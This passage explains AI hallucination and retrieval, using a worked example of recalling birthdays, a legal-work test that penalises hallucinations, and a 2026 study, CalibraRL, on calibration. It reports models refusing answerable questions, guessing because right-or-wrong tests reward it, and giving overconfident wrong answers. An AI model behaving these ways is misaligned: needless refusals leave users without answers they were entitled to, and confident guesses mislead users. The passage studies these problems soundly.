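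The number of errors a search can fix depends on where it looks. Of the 28 birthdays that the large model couldn't give, 2 were in its training corpus but not stored, 6 were stored but not recalled, and 20 were not in the corpus. A perfect database compiled from the corpus would supply the 8 that were there and raise accuracy from 72 to 80 percent. Suppose that the wider web has pages about 15 more of the people, but for 2 of them the search returns someone else with the same name. With web search, the model gets 93 right and 2 wrong. The last 5 birthdays are recorded nowhere, so the model can either decline to answer or guess and almost certainly be wrong.

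A right-or-wrong test would still reward guessing on those 5, because the proof about scoring also applies to models with search. Kalai and colleagues add that accuracy will never reach 100 percent, whatever the model's size or the quality of its search, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Search also may not help with errors that don't come from missing facts, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

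Search also makes errors easier to catch, since readers and evaluators can compare an answer with its source. For example, Artificial Analysis, in its version of the company Harvey's test of legal work, checks everything a model writes against the documents supplied for the task. Work that contains a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. But an answer can match its source and still be wrong, because the source may be mistaken or describe a different person.

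A model also has to judge whether the documents it found settle the question, and it can be overconfident about this too. *CalibraRL* (2026) studied models that answer using retrieved documents. More confident answers were right more often, but confidence and accuracy differed by about 32 percentage points on average, mostly because the models were overconfident. Many wrong answers had confidence above 80 percent, so a rule of declining to answer below 75 percent would have let them through.

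*CalibraRL* also looked for needless refusals. It gave a model the same question several times and, where the model declined on only some attempts, counted how often its answers were right. If they usually were, the refusals had probably deprived the user of a good answer. The training method therefore penalizes gaps between confidence and correctness, so a confident error receives a larger penalty than a hesitant one. It also adjusts the reward for declining a question according to how well the model does when it attempts that question.
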